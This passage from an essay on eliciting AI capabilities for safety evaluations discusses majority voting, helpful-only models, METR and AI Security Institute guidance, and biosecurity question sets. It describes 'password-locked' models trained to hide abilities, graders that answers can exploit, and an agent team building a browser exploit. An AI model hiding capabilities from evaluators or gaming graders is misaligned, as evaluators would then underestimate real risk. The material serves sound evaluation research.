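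With 60 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a model that scores 76% could easily be as good as the experts. To calculate confidence intervals in the o3 card, OpenAI resamples the attempts on each problem but not the problems, and it acknowledges that this can make the intervals too narrow. A cautious evaluator would compare the upper end of the model's interval with the threshold, since the aim is to rule a capability out.

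### Why a vote is not an upper bound

A majority vote picks one answer, but a user who can test several answers may do better. Suppose a scientist asks a model why an experiment failed, and the model gives the right explanation in 20% of its replies and the same wrong one in 40%. A majority vote over many replies will almost always return the wrong explanation, but a scientist who tests the suggestions in five replies has a 67% chance of finding the right one. Laboratory tests take time and money, which limits how many suggestions the scientist can test, so the success rate would fall between the majority-vote and any-correct scores. That range can be wide, as Minerva's two scores on MATH differ by about 41 points.

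Because voting can also lower accuracy, an evaluator looking for a high estimate should calculate the single-sample score too.

A vote among short answers would not reveal the abilities a model can gain from tools or longer work. Access to a web browser raised the o3 launch model's score on the tacit-knowledge test by 7%, though it did not help o4-mini. Giving a model more time to work can matter far more. In a test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the model up to 64 helper agents and asked it to break into a widely used web browser. Within 29 hours, it found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. That version of the browser lacked some standard protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

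Further training can remove a model's refusals, but it may also make the model less accurate. SecureBio tested gpt-5-thinking and a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to answer harmful requests. On questions about human pathogens, the ordinary model scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version 42.9%. For o3, the scores were 58.3% and 46.0%. Refusals on these tests were rare or absent, so removing them could do little to raise scores. An evaluator who tests just the helpful-only version could therefore underestimate the released model's accuracy.

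OpenAI writes in the o1 card that it aims to test the "worst known case" but that its results are still a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer attempts could reveal more. It repeats the warning in later cards, including Astra's. A majority-vote score below a threshold therefore doesn't prove that the model is safe.

### Guidance and legal requirements

In March 2024, METR published elicitation guidelines for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, but much of the advice also applies to question sets. METR recommends, at a minimum, training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and letting it reason in writing. If an evaluator has several versions of the model or of the software around it, METR recommends using whichever performs best.

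The winner's curse makes the best version's score somewhat too high. In a safety test, overestimating a capability is less harmful than underestimating it, but the evaluator should still report how many versions they compared.

The guidelines divide a model's failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on almost any task, such as a refusal, a formatting mistake or a bug in the test software. The evaluator should fix them and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success.
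- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult concept. The evaluator should try to reduce them on a development set but let those that remain on the test count against the model.
- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, careful checking can use up the token limit before the model finishes. The evaluator can either fix them during the test or look for a general solution on the development set.

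OpenAI counts refusals as successes, following one of METR's options. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

METR also suggests checking the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In tests, prompting alone has often failed to reveal deliberately hidden capabilities, while a small amount of further training has usually revealed them.

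In its protocol, the AI Security Institute asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot and record failed attempts as well as successful ones. They should try every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought. The institute also recommends considering who might misuse the model, since people differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. Most people lack the skill or computing power to run a large team of agents, but almost anyone can sample 32 short replies.

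For its question sets, the institute has averaged the grades of several answers rather than taking a vote among them. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe generating about five answers per question. They add that the best answer may be more informative for some risks, provided that it is really better and hasn't merely exploited a weakness in the grading. They also tune the elicitation for each model, because some respond well to worked examples and others are sensitive to temperature.

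The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimizes the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. It should also match what realistic misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model. The code mentions extra compute at test time, tools, prompting and further training as possible methods, but does not require a majority vote or a particular number of samples.

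### Objections to multiple-choice tests

Critics argue that a high multiple-choice score may not mean that a model could help with a real attack. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note that a model can find the right answer by ruling out the other options, which a user with an open-ended problem can't do. Their institute therefore relies more on open-ended questions, which are also closer to how people use chatbots.

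The question format can also hide progress. On SecureBio's virology test, o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to choose a single correct option. In a harder version, the model has to select every true statement and no false ones. Reed and colleagues report that SecureBio found o3 scored 44% on this version and o1 scored 35%. Both models may have reached the highest score that the easier version can usefully measure.

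Asking the model to select every true statement answers part of the objection. If a question has four statements and at least one is true, there are 15 possible selections, so a random guess is right less than 7% of the time. With ten statements, it is right about 0.1% of the time. A program can still score the answers easily, and the evaluator can take a vote across samples on the complete selection.

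A harder objection is that laboratory work requires practical skill as well as knowledge. OpenAI argued in the o1 card that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats because the models could not replace hands-on skills. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks, as earlier OpenAI models had. Once several generations of models have outscored every expert, another high score adds little evidence about what a novice could do with the model's help.

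Defenders can reply that these tests are more useful for ruling out a danger than for proving one. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory problems, even with good elicitation and a vote among its sampled answers, is unlikely to be much help in solving them. A high score shows only that the evaluator can't rule out the danger this way and needs other evidence. OpenAI uses the tests this way. GPT-6 Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, while noting that laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion. OpenAI is also considering retiring two of the four tests because models may have reached the highest scores those tests can usefully measure.

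Experts are too slow and expensive to grade every answer to open-ended questions, so the AI Security Institute uses a language model as a grader and compares its grades with experts' grades on about 50 answers from each new system. The institute found that taking the most common of several grades for the same answer made the grader more accurate. Five grades were often enough and more than ten added little, but improving the grader's prompt helped more than repeated grading did.
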